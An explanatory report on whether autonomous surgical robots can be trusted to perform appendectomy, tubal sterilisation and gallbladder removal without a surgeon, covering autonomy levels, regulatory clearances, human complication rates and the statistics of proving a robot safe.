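# Can autonomous surgical robots be trusted to perform routine abdominal operations without human oversight?

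## What autonomous surgery means and which operations are in question

An autonomous surgical robot uses its own software to decide on and carry out some or all of the movements of an operation. Most surgical robots in hospitals today are teleoperated, meaning that a surgeon sits at a console and steers every movement of the instruments. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in the robotic share of general surgery from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. Research groups are now training software to do parts of such operations with nobody at the controls. Their work raises the question of whether a robot could do a routine abdominal operation, such as removing an appendix or closing the fallopian tubes, with no surgeon watching or ready to step in. As of early December 2026, there is no known report of a robot completing an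 abdominal operation on a person without a surgeon controlling or supervising it.

### The steps of a keyhole operation

In well-equipped hospitals, surgeons usually do these operations by the keyhole method, or laparoscopy. An anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep, gives a drug that relaxes the muscles and connects a breathing machine. The surgeon makes a small cut, often at the navel, and inserts a trocar, a tube that carries instruments through the abdominal wall. Carbon dioxide flows into the abdomen and lifts the wall away from the organs. Entering the abdomen carries its own risks, because bowel and large blood vessels lie close beneath the wall and the surgeon does not yet have a full view of them. The surgeon then passes a camera through the first trocar and uses it to see inside while placing two or three more. The cuts are 0.5 to 1.5 cm long.

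The team tilts the table so that the bowel slides out of the way, and a grasping instrument pulls the target organ taut. The surgeon then dissects the organ from the tissue around it until its vessels and ducts are exposed and can be told apart. The surgeon closes each one with clips, a loop of thread, staples or heat that fuses its walls before cutting it. A vessel that is cut or torn before it is closed bleeds, and if the surgeon cuts the wrong duct, the patient may need a second, larger operation to repair it. The surgeon removes the organ in a small bag through one of the trocar openings, checks for bleeding, lets out the gas, withdraws the trocars and closes the wounds.

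Research on autonomy has concentrated on the steps between entering the abdomen and closing it. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, reviews robots that drive needles, tie knots and hold tissue aside, mostly in bench-top trials. If a robot like these worked without a surgeon, a person or another machine would still have to enter the abdomen safely and close it afterwards.

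### Appendectomy, tubal sterilisation and cholecystectomy

Appendectomy is the removal of the appendix, a narrow tube, closed at one end, on the first part of the large bowel. The operation usually treats appendicitis, so it is often an emergency, and the tissue is often swollen and fragile. The surgeon finds the appendix, which may lie behind the bowel or down in the pelvis, seals the small artery that feeds it, closes its base and cuts it off. If the appendix has burst, the surgeon also has to deal with pus and with loops of bowel stuck together. Surgeons in the United States do about 250,000 appendectomies a year, according to Yang, Kang and colleagues.

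Tubal sterilisation is permanent contraception. The fallopian tubes carry eggs from the ovaries to the womb, and the surgeon blocks them with clips or rings, burns and cuts them, or removes them. The patient is generally healthy and can choose when to have the operation. The most common mistake is to confuse the tube with a nearby ligament that looks somewhat like it, so the surgeon follows the tube to its fringed outer end before closing it. This mistake may cause no symptoms and go unnoticed until the patient becomes pregnant years later. Instrument sterilisation, which kills all microorganisms on equipment before it touches a patient, is a separate process that a robot needs for any operation.

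Cholecystectomy is the removal of the gallbladder, a pouch under the liver that stores bile. The usual reason is painful gallstones. The surgeon lifts the gallbladder, clears the tissue around its duct and artery, and checks that these two structures and no others run into it. This check, called the critical view of safety, guards against the most feared error, cutting the main bile duct, which drains the liver. The surgeon then clips and cuts the gallbladder's duct and artery and peels the gallbladder off the liver.

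Research on autonomy in soft tissue has focused on basic skills such as stitching and handling tissue, as Khanna, Raison and colleagues report in *At the cutting edge* (2025). One advanced prototype, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), sews bowel together. Some recent experiments instead attempt part of a gallbladder removal, probably for practical reasons. The operation is very common, with more than 750,000 a year in the United States. It has named phases with a checkpoint between them, and the clipping and cutting phase needs only a few kinds of instrument. Slaughterhouses can supply pig livers with the gallbladder still attached. Pigs have no appendix, and a robotic appendectomy experiment used rabbits instead. Results from the gallbladder carry over only in part to the other two operations. A healthy pig organ on a bench is unlike an infected appendix, and no bench test can show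 whether a woman will become pregnant five years after sterilization.

### Levels of autonomy

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) set out the usual scale for a surgical robot's autonomy, taking the idea from the levels of automation for cars. In the table, the level 3 example comes from Attanasio and colleagues, and the others follow the 2017 article.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Surgical example |
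|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hands | Makes every movement | A teleoperated robot that scales down the hand's motion |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains a movement | Keeps continuous control | Software barriers that hold an instrument out of a forbidden area |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs one task | Specifies the task, starts it and monitors it | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it |
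| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan | The robot works out the position of each stitch from live images, then sews |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises | A robotic trainee operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the entire operation | Nothing | None exists |

Experts apply the scale differently. The 2017 article puts teleoperation at level 0, whereas Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, put it at level 1 and keep level 0 for operations without a robot. They grade AquaBeam, which cuts away prostate tissue with a jet of water, at level 2, while Khanna and colleagues grade it at level 3 on the same scale. The surgeon draws the area for removal and the machine then works inside it unaided, so the disagreement is about how much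 of the planning the robot does. The levels also do not measure danger, since a level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles can do far less harm than a level 1 robot operating beside the main bile duct.

Whether a surgeon must be present depends on the difference between levels 4 and 5. Lee and colleagues define a level 4 robot as one that can finish the operation unaided but may ask the surgeon to intervene when its uncertainty passes a safe limit, so a surgeon has to be there to respond. A level 5 robot has to handle every adverse event without asking. The 2017 article describes level 5 broadly, as a machine that can do everything a general surgeon does, and places it "in the realm of science fiction". A robot that removes an appendix unsupervised would need level 5 autonomy only for that operation, including its complications.

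### A robot in the room, a robot moving by itself, a robot alone

News reports often confuse these three situations. In July 2026 the University of California San Diego announced that a humanoid robot nicknamed Surgie had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. The subheading of Curl (2026), *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, corrected the headline by explaining that surgeons controlled the robots remotely. El Tabloide's *Por primera vez, robots humanoides realizan una cirugía en un cerdo vivo* wrongly reported that two robots did the second operation autonomously. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti. Teleoperace obešla limity jemné motoriky*, the surgeon sat at a console a few metres from the animal and a second doctor assisted at the table. Surgie had no autonomy, so the operation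 was level 0 on the 2017 scale.

*Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026) describes telesurgery, in which the surgeon may be hundreds of miles from the patient. That surgeon still makes every movement. AquaBeam, by contrast, moves by itself while a surgeon stands by throughout. Lee and colleagues note that a surgeon may supervise at any level of autonomy, so even a highly autonomous robot may be supervised. Human oversight is absent only when a robot moves by itself and no qualified person can take over.

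Attanasio and colleagues also distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine follows a predictable routine with small adjustments and fails when conditions differ too much from those its designers expected, whereas an autonomous machine can make a new plan. An automatic robot can be adequate when a surgeon is there to handle patients who don't fit the routine, but a robot operating without a surgeon has to replan for itself.

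### How a robot learns an operation from recordings

Many recent experimental robots use a policy, which is software trained to compute the next small movement from camera images and the positions of the instruments. The robot makes that movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the policy computes the next movement. Developers often train a policy by imitation learning, in which they record video and instrument movements while people do the task, then adjust the software until it responds to a recorded image with roughly the movement the person made. SRT-H, a robot that has clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of gallbladders taken from pigs, was trained this way.

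Attanasio and colleagues describe two earlier, more modest systems. One was a neural network that learned the gestures of knot tying from manual examples. The other turned recordings of hand-sewn stitches into paths on artificial tissue with an accuracy of 2 mm. The known weakness of learning from examples is drift, in which a small error takes the instruments to a position that no surgeon in the recordings reached. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Developers can reduce drift by recording corrections as well as smooth performances.

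Khanna and colleagues doubt that such methods can go far enough. They argue that surgeons rely on tacit knowledge, or skill they cannot put into words, which software may never reproduce. Imitation learning partly answers this objection, because a policy can copy a skill that nobody has put into words. Rare events are a harder problem, because a policy can copy only what somebody recorded, and a complication that occurs once in several thousand operations may not appear in the recordings.

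### Which robots regulators have cleared

Lee and colleagues made the fullest count of surgical robots on the American market. They took every record since January 2015 from two databases of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and searched a third, a register of device models, for robots. After removing duplicates they screened 37,981 records and read 6,445 documents in full, from which they identified 49 distinct robots. They then graded each by its most advanced function:

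| Level | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Of the four at level 2, only Senhance is for keyhole surgery in the abdomen, and the automated movement the review lists for it is camera control. The review therefore includes no robot that cuts or clips an abdominal organ by itself, except AquaBeam if the prostate counts as one. The FDA documents mentioned machine learning for only two robots, which used it to match scans to the patient's body, steer a camera or take measurements.

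These percentages are based on the number of designs, so a robot in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one that hardly anybody bought. One researcher did the screening, and the search ended in December 2023. Clearance is also limited as evidence, because 44 of the 49 robots came through a procedure in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and only 19 had clinical test data with their submissions.

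Developments since then have mostly extended teleoperation. On 17 November 2026 Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot for cholecystectomy and appendectomy, with a surgeon at the console. Yang, Kang and colleagues wrote in July that laparoscopic robots remain largely teleoperated, and they expect automation to begin with minor tasks such as holding the camera steady. They explain that bone is rigid and easy to track, while abdominal organs stretch, slide and vary between patients, and the robot's main source of information about them is the camera picture. In September the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on surgical robots (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It also called a public workshop for 2 and 3 December on robots with autonomous or remote functions, saying it wanted to better understand how people use such devices and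 to help it evaluate their benefits and risks (FDA, 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*).

### What would have to be true before the surgeon could leave

Human oversight means that a qualified person watches the operation and can stop the robot, or take over from it, in time to prevent harm. If the surgeon left, an anaesthetist and nurses would presumably stay, but they could not finish the operation. Stopping the robot would often not be enough. Unlike a self-driving car, which can usually pull over, a robot that halts with an artery half cut leaves a patient bleeding, and somebody may have to open the abdomen to save them. Khanna and colleagues want a surgical team that can take over in such cases. They also note that routine operations involve unexpected findings, unusual anatomy and the effects of earlier surgery, so a hospital could not avoid the problem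 just by giving the robot the easy cases.

Before the surgeon could leave, the robot would have to complete the whole operation at least as safely as surgeons do, in the patients hospitals actually treat. It would have to notice its own errors and either correct them or keep the patient safe until help came, reliably enough that patients did not die for lack of a surgeon in the room. The equipment would have to stay sterile with no surgeon there to notice a lapse, and some person or company would have to take responsibility for the injuries that still occurred.

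## How safe these operations are when humans perform them

Death is so rare in these three operations that its rate can be measured only with data from national registers and large hospital networks. Serious complications are more common, occurring in between about one in thirty and one in several thousand operations. The patient's condition affects the risk so much that each operation needs at least two standards, one for simple cases and one for complicated ones.

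### Appendectomy

Appendicitis is complicated when the appendix has burst or pus has collected around it, and otherwise simple. *Risk of emergency surgery for complicated appendicitis* (Yamada, Endo and colleagues, 2020) used a register that covers more than 97% of operations in Japan to follow 109,256 adults for 30 days after an appendectomy. *Laparoscopic appendectomy as the gold standard* (Schildberg, Weber and colleagues, 2025) used billing records for 31,988 adults in 68 German hospitals. In the table, conversion means the surgeon began with the keyhole method but had to open the abdomen. A serious complication is one that required another procedure or intensive care, or killed the patient.

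| Outcome | Simple | Complicated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.03% | 0.13% | Yamada and colleagues |
| Serious complication within 30 days | 0.8% | 3.0% | Yamada and colleagues |
| Conversion to open surgery | 0.7% | 9.5% | Schildberg and colleagues |
| Second intervention | 1% | 6% | MUSTANG, an American study cited by Yamada and colleagues |

The Japanese patients in the complicated group had an abscess, and the study excluded those whose infection had spread through the whole abdomen. The complicated group's median age was 52, compared with 41 for the simple cases. Yamada and colleagues did not adjust for age, so the state of the appendix probably explains only part of the difference in deaths. More than a third of all patients had open surgery from the start, so the Japanese rates do not describe the keyhole operation alone.

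In the German records, surgeons converted 0.4% of keyhole operations to open surgery in the mildest group, 7.3% when the appendix had burst but the infection was still local, and 14.5% when it had spread through the abdomen. Twelve of the 923 converted patients died in hospital, compared with 19 of the 29,992 whose surgery stayed keyhole. The converted patients were older and had more other illnesses, so conversion is partly a sign of a harder case. A robot built only for keyhole surgery cannot convert, so if it met the same obstacles as these surgeons, about one complicated case in ten would still need a surgeon.

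Studies rarely report reoperation separately for simple and burst appendices. The MUSTANG figures in the table are the nearest match, but they count second interventions, which can include draining an abscess through the skin. *Effectiveness of intraoperative peritoneal lavage with saline in patient with intra-abdominal infections*, a review of trials on rinsing the abdomen with salt water, found that surgeons reoperated on 2.9% of appendicitis patients who had the rinse and 1.7% of those who did not. The 23 reoperations among 1,019 patients were too few to show whether rinsing made a difference. Abscesses are more common than reoperations. In *AbcApp*, which compared keyhole and open surgery for complicated appendicitis, 12.3% of patients in each group developed an abscess inside the abdomen.

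Many patients with simple appendicitis, which looks like the natural place for a robot to start, may not need an operation. In the trial *Non-operative treatment strategy versus surgery for children with simple appendicitis*, 105 of the 151 children first treated without surgery still had their appendix a year later. If hospitals treat more simple cases this way, the remaining operations will be harder on average.

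### Tubal sterilisation

In *Complications of interval laparoscopic tubal sterilization*, Jamieson, Hillis and colleagues (2000) counted complications in 9,475 women who had keyhole sterilisation at a time unconnected with a recent pregnancy. Their data came from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization, which followed women who had tubal sterilisation between 1978 and 1987. The complication rate was 1.6 per 100 operations, or 0.9 under a stricter definition of unplanned major surgery. One woman had a life-threatening complication and none died.

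A recent Swedish trial reports higher complication rates, mainly because it counted milder problems. *Salpingectomy versus tubal occlusion in laparoscopic sterilisation (SALSTER)* (Strandell, Magarakis et al., 2024) compared removing the fallopian tubes with closing them. The researchers asked every woman about symptoms eight weeks after surgery and had a doctor assess the answers. Complications followed 8.1% of removals and 6.2% of closures, but only one woman in each group (0.2%) had a severe one.

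SALSTER was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The researchers agreed among themselves on a margin of ten percentage points. With that margin, a method that doubled the complication rate could have narrowly passed, so a trial of an unsupervised robot would need a much smaller margin. Strandell and colleagues add that a trial of severe complications alone would need very many patients.

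Tubal sterilization also has to prevent pregnancy. *The risk of pregnancy after tubal sterilization* (1996) followed 10,685 women in the Collaborative Review for 8 to 14 years. It found 143 failures and a ten-year rate of about 18.5 pregnancies per 1,000 women. Clips had the highest rate, at 36.5 per 1,000, and burning the tube with one type of electric current had one of the lowest, at 7.5. Younger women had higher rates, reaching 54.3 per 1,000 with another type of current.

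Newer survey data suggest that sterilisation fails several times more often than the older estimate. *Pregnancy after Tubal Sterilization in the United States, 2002 to 2015* uses four rounds of a national survey of women aged 15 to 44. In the latest round, an estimated 2.9% had become pregnant within a year of the operation and 8.4% within ten years. The women reported these pregnancies themselves, and such reports can be wrong. In *Long-Term Failure Rates of Interval Filshie Clips*, a study of 547 women with one brand of clip, the ten-year rate was 9.8 per 1,000 when the researchers counted every reported pregnancy and 2.8 when they counted only those they could verify. However, California insurance data quoted in *Up to 1 in 20 People Can Get Pregnant After Tubal Sterilization* also showed 2.64% of women pregnant within a year of keyhole sterilisation. The older estimate is probably too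 low for operations done today, but the survey does not establish by how much.

Patients and doctors have in practice accepted a wide range of failure rates. O'Dwyer (2024), a family doctor commenting on the survey, suggests that some patients might accept a rate of about 5%, since the contraceptive pill and patch fail at about 9%. But *What Are the Chances You'll Get Pregnant After a Tubal Ligation?* (Fernandez, 2024) reports that the survey's researchers advise women who most want to avoid pregnancy to choose an arm implant or an intrauterine device instead. A robot that placed clips as well as surgeons do would still leave women with several times the risk of pregnancy they would have with the best surgical methods.

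Sterilization can fail in several ways that stay hidden for years. The surgeon may mistake a ligament for the tube or close the tube only partly, a clip may slip later, or the cut ends may grow back together. A woman with an open tube may not conceive for a long time, and the Collaborative Review was still recording new pregnancies years after surgery. About a third of its 143 pregnancies were ectopic, meaning the embryo had implanted outside the womb, which can cause dangerous bleeding. If the surgeon removes the tubes, a laboratory can confirm within days that the specimens are the right organs. No such check exists for a clip left in the body, so a robot that repeatedly misplaced clips could treat many women before anyone noticed.

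### Cholecystectomy

The main measure of safety in gallbladder surgery is the rate of bile duct injury. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of national databases and earlier reviews, puts major injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones. Including minor injuries raises the rates to 0.4% and 0.8%. Surgeons in the United States perform more than 750,000 of these operations a year, so the rates for major injury would mean between 750 and 2,250 injured patients.

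The risk also varies among patients having the same keyhole operation. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports bile duct injuries in 0.15% of low-risk patients and 0.33% of high-risk patients after keyhole surgery without a robot. Surgeons have also improved over time. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites an analysis of 307,788 cases in which the injury rate fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014. Developers should therefore compare a robot with current surgeons, because a robot that matched surgeons of the late 1990s would injure patients at about three times the rate of surgeons in the early 2010s.

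Surgeons often miss a bile duct injury when it happens. The *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* report that surgeons notice between 25% and 92% of these injuries during the operation, depending on the study, and that late detection nearly doubles the risk of death. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) found that, among patients sent to one specialist hospital in Queensland, surgeons had recognised 43 of 65 injuries (66%) during the operation. Human oversight therefore does not guarantee that anyone will notice an error, including the surgeon who made it.

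### Entering the abdomen

Every keyhole operation carries a risk of injury from the first puncture. Llarena, Shah and Milad (2015), in *Bowel injury in gynecologic laparoscopy*, combined 90 studies covering 474,063 operations. They found one bowel injury in every 769 operations overall, and one in 3,333 for tubal sterilisation. Where the studies gave a cause, 55% of the injuries happened while surgeons were inserting the gas needle or a trocar. These instruments can also injure blood vessels. *Complications of Veress Needle Versus Open Technique in Abdominal Surgeries* gives rates of up to 0.2% for blood vessel injuries and 0.1% to 0.2% for holes in the bowel.

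A robot that took over only after the trocars were in place could not prevent entry injuries. But automating entry would be hard to justify, because surgeons have not agreed on how best to do it. *Laparoscopic entry techniques* compared the methods across 25 randomised trials with 6,950 patients, after two decades of debate had not settled which was safest.

In Llarena and colleagues' review, 154 of 375 bowel injuries (41%) were diagnosed more than a day late. All five patients who died were in this group, a death rate of about 1 in 31. No patient died when the surgeon found the injury during the operation. But according to *Beyond Reported Rates*, bowel burned by a heated instrument may look normal until the tissue dies and the bowel leaks. Neither a surgeon nor software would see such a burn by checking the camera picture at the end of the operation, so the patient's safety would depend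 on somebody recognising the fever and pain afterwards.

### How routine cases become difficult

A routine operation is one that surgeons do often, but it can still be difficult in some patients. One common reason is adhesions, bands of scar tissue that bind organs to each other or to the abdominal wall. In the review *Bowel injury as a complication of laparoscopy* (2004), 69% of bowel injuries occurred in patients with adhesions or an earlier open operation. In Jamieson and colleagues' study of sterilisation, earlier abdominal or pelvic surgery doubled the odds of a complication. The women in SALSTER were mostly healthy and in their thirties, yet about a third had already had such surgery, most often a caesarean section.

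Scans cannot reliably identify the easy cases before surgery. *Appendicolith appendicitis* covers 309 patients who had a hard lump of stool blocking the appendix. Scans suggested simple appendicitis in 79.6% of them, but surgeons found it in only 55.3%. These patients are more likely than most people with appendicitis to have a burst or dying appendix, so the gap may be smaller in patients without a blockage.

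A wrong diagnosis can lead surgeons to remove a normal appendix. *A comparison of intra-operative diagnosis to histopathological diagnosis of acute appendicitis* reports that in more than 1,000 operations, surgeons judged 9.8% of appendices to be normal, while the laboratory later found that 15.3% were. The error is more common in some groups. *Is pelvic ultrasound useful in the clinical assessment and management of women*, a study at one hospital, found that 45 of 211 appendices (21.3%) taken from women with pain in the lower right abdomen were normal. Careful patient selection can lower the rate. In the trial of children with simple appendicitis, surgeons removed a normal appendix in 2.6% of cases.

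When the appendix is healthy, something else may be causing the pain. *Unusual histopathological findings in appendectomy specimens with clinical diagnosis of acute appendicitis* lists another condition in 72 of 1,510 patients (4.8%). These conditions included ovarian cysts, tumours, dead sections of small bowel and a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Some of them immediately require a different operation, on an organ that a robot trained only for appendectomy could not treat. Because the patient is asleep, someone else has to decide whether, for example, to remove an ovary or to close the wound and discuss it later.

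Pregnancy and unusual anatomy can also cause surprises. A growing womb can push the appendix out of its usual place and leaves less room for instruments. A woman may have conceived a few days before tubal sterilisation, too recently for a test to detect. Around the gallbladder, a duct may join the main bile duct in an unusual place, and a surgeon or robot expecting the usual layout may cut the wrong duct.

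How often the plan changes depends on what counts as a change. In the German appendectomy records, surgeons converted 3.0% of keyhole operations to open surgery. An earlier German analysis, *Diagnostic, Therapy and Complications in Acute Appendicitis of 19,749 Cases*, reports that surgeons converted mainly because they could not make out the situation through the camera. In SALSTER, 26 of 499 women assigned to tube removal had a different procedure, as did 10 of 509 assigned to closure, though some of these changes may have been unrelated to what the surgeon found. One woman's pelvic organs were so stuck together that the surgeon could reach only one tube. Another had a bowel injury that required open surgery, and the surgeon left her tubes alone. In a third woman, gas spread under the skin during entry, and the surgeon stopped before reaching the abdomen.

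*The role of laparoscopy in suspicious abdomen pain in children* reports the highest figure, with laparoscopy changing the diagnosis in 49 of 84 children. Doctors had chosen those children because their pain was hard to explain, so the figure does not apply to ordinary appendicitis. These studies suggest that a robot would encounter a situation outside the standard plan in at least a few of every hundred patients.

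### The case for operating without a surgeon

Most of these results come from countries with plenty of surgeons. The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated in 2015 that five billion people could not get safe, affordable surgery when they needed it, and that poorer countries needed 143 million more operations a year. Someone with a burst appendix and no surgeon within reach may get no operation at all, so a robot considerably worse than a German surgeon could still be the better option for them.

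But an operation needs more than a surgeon. The same commission counted anaesthetists and obstetricians in the shortage, and keyhole surgery usually needs a general anaesthetic, trained nurses, a gas supply and dependable electricity. Anaesthesia also carries its own risks. Of 29 deaths linked to tubal sterilisation in the United States between 1977 and 1981, 11 followed complications of anaesthesia, the largest group. A robot would help most in a hospital that had everything except a surgeon, but nobody there could open the abdomen if the robot failed. The commission's totals do not show how many such hospitals exist.

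For tubal sterilisation, training more clinicians would also be cheaper than using robots. A clinician with basic surgical training can reach the tubes through a small cut in the lower abdomen, using simple equipment and local rather than general anaesthetic.

Surgeons also differ in skill, and a robot could in principle give every patient the same standard of work. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for a video of themselves doing a keyhole stomach bypass. Other surgeons rated the videos without knowing whose they were. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. A stomach bypass is harder than an appendectomy, so the gap may be narrower in simpler operations. Serious errors are also spread across many surgeons.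 *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* cites estimates that between a third and a half of surgeons in the United States and British Columbia have caused a major bile duct injury.

Injury rates vary among surgeons, so a robot that matched the average would be safer for patients of the weakest surgeons but riskier for patients of the best. Hospitals would struggle to tell which surgeons were which from injury records alone. At a rate of 0.1%, a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would cause about one major bile duct injury a decade, so a clean record is weak evidence of skill. Any flaw in the robot's software would be present in every hospital that used it, while one surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients.

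Fatigue is the weakest of these arguments on present evidence. *Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (Govindarajan et al., 2015) compared planned daytime operations in Ontario by surgeons who had treated patients after midnight with operations by the same surgeons after a night without such work. Patients died, were readmitted or had a complication after 22.2% of the operations that followed night work and 22.4% of the others. The surgeons may have postponed cases when they felt too tired, and the study did not cover operations done during the night itself, when many emergency appendectomies take place. A robot would not tire at night, but the anaesthetist, the nurses and any surgeon called in to take over would.

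## How many operations it would take to prove a robot safe alone

Robots are as hard to assess as surgeons when the harm is as rare as a major bile duct injury, because a dangerous robot can easily complete the same short run of successful operations as a safe one.

### Operations without a failure

Suppose a robot does n operations and none of them fails. If its true failure rate is p, and one operation has no effect on the next, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the run less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

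p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 operations, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule because, during the boom in keyhole surgery, some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their own patients.

If a robot completes every operation without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 31% after 8 operations, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. The SRT-H robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in its test, but a robot that fails 30% of the time would have a 6% chance of doing the same.

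Surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in about 0.1% of planned gallbladder removals. To show that its rate is lower, a robot would have to do about 3,000 of these operations without causing one. If it caused a single injury, the number would rise to about 4,700. A robot exactly as safe as surgeons would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 operations without an injury. To have an 80% chance, it would need to be about 13 times safer than they are.

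Evidence gathered before the first patient can reduce the number of operations needed. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a stated degree of belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it as results come in. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this for events nobody has yet seen, on the grounds that "it is better to be candid than conservative". This is risky because, with no failures to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

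Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out a cautious version for driverless cars. The assessor states only a limited belief that the evidence can justify, and the method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure in advance that a robot injures the bile duct in no more than 0.01% of operations. By their formula, about 1,700 clean operations would make that assessor 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%. An assessor who began only 50% sure would need about 3,300, which is more than the rule of three asks for. (The two methods mean different things by 95%, so the comparison is loose.)

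For a car, some of that advance confidence can come from a simple safety system that stops the vehicle, which engineers can check by conventional methods. Stopping does not make a surgical robot safe in the same way, so its makers would have less basis for strong confidence in advance.

These calculations assume that neither the robot nor the conditions it works in change. If the developers retrain the policy, the failure rate may change, so strictly the count of operations starts again. The same is true if the robot moves from healthy patients to infected ones. Zhao and colleagues show how to carry over some of the earlier evidence, but only if the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related.

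### How errors add up over many steps

An operation succeeds only if every step does. If 17 steps each succeed 99% of the time and fail independently, the operation succeeds 84% of the time (0.99^17). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. For the operation to fail only 0.1% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.994% of the time.

Breaking an operation into steps does not produce extra evidence. Eight clean operations of 17 steps contain 136 clean steps, which gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per step if all the steps are equally difficult. Combining that bound over 17 steps gives the original 31% for the whole operation. If each step is instead judged only on its own eight trials, its bound is 31%, and the combined bound for the operation rises to 99.8%, although the operation has never failed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*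 criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds.

Errors matter less if the robot can detect and repair them. In *SRT-H* (2025), when the robot's clip applier reached for two tubes instead of one, or its grasper missed the gallbladder, a second layer of software issued a correction and the robot tried again. If a step goes wrong with probability e, and the robot detects and repairs a fraction c of its errors, the step fails with probability e(1 − c). With a 1% error rate per step and 90% of errors repaired, the 17-step operation succeeds 98% of the time instead of 84%. To reduce the operation's failure rate to 0.1%, the robot would have to repair 99.4% of its errors.

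The formula overestimates the success rate if it treats all errors as repairable, because a robot can retry a missed grasp but can't undo a cut to a duct. If two of the 17 steps are cuts, each with a 1% chance of going through the wrong structure, the operation will succeed at most about 98% of the time, even if the other 15 steps are perfect. For those two steps, the robot has to detect the error before the blades close.

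It is also doubtful that steps fail independently, because inflamed or scarred tissue makes every step harder in the same patient. Suppose that no step fails in nine patients out of ten, and that each step has a 10% chance of failing in the tenth. The average step still fails 1% of the time, but 92% of operations succeed, compared with 84% if failures were independent. All the failures occur in the difficult patients, 83% of whose operations fail. A trial of eight patients would have a 43% chance of including no difficult patients.

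Smoke or blood on the lens may cause the robot to cut in the wrong place and also prevent the software from detecting the error. In that case, the fraction of errors repaired would be lowest in the operations with the most errors, and a figure measured in clear conditions would be too high.

### Comparing the robot with surgeons

A fairer test than a clean run is a non-inferiority trial like SALSTER, in which researchers would set a margin in advance and randomly assign patients to the robot or to surgeons. The usual approximate formula for the number of patients in each arm is

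n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [r(1 − r) + s(1 − s)] / d²

Here r and s are the injury rates expected with the robot and with surgeons, and d is the margin. This form assumes that the two true rates are equal. Researchers set z₁ to 1.645 if they accept a 5% chance of passing a robot whose injury rate is higher than surgeons' by exactly d. They set z₂ to 0.842 if they want an 80% chance (the trial's power) of passing a robot as good as surgeons.

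With an injury rate of 0.3% in both arms and a margin of 0.3 percentage points, the trial would need 2.487² × 2 × 0.003 × 0.997 / 0.003², or about 4,100 patients per arm. Each arm would have only about 12 expected injuries, so the result would depend on very few patients. The margin is also loose, because it allows the robot's injury rate to be almost double that of the other arm. Halving the margin would quadruple the trial to about 16,400 patients per arm, and a stricter error limit of 2.5% would raise the original 4,100 to about 5,200.

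The table applies both tests to some of the human rates already described. The trial sizes use a margin equal to the human rate.

| Harm | Rate with surgeons | Operations needed with no such harm | Trial patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious complication, simple appendectomy | 0.8% | 370 | 1,500 |
| Major bile duct injury, emergency cholecystectomy | 0.3% | 1,000 | 4,100 |
| Major bile duct injury, planned cholecystectomy | 0.1% | 3,000 | 12,400 |
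| Death, simple appendectomy | 0.03% | 10,000 | 41,200 |

This problem is much larger for driverless cars. Americans drive about 100 million miles for every road death, and according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone cannot prove the cars safe. Surgical injuries are far more common per operation than road deaths are per mile. A trial with 8,200 patients would need about 1% of the gallbladder removals done in the United States in a year, so it would be expensive but possible. Proving that a robot causes no more deaths than surgeons do would be much harder.

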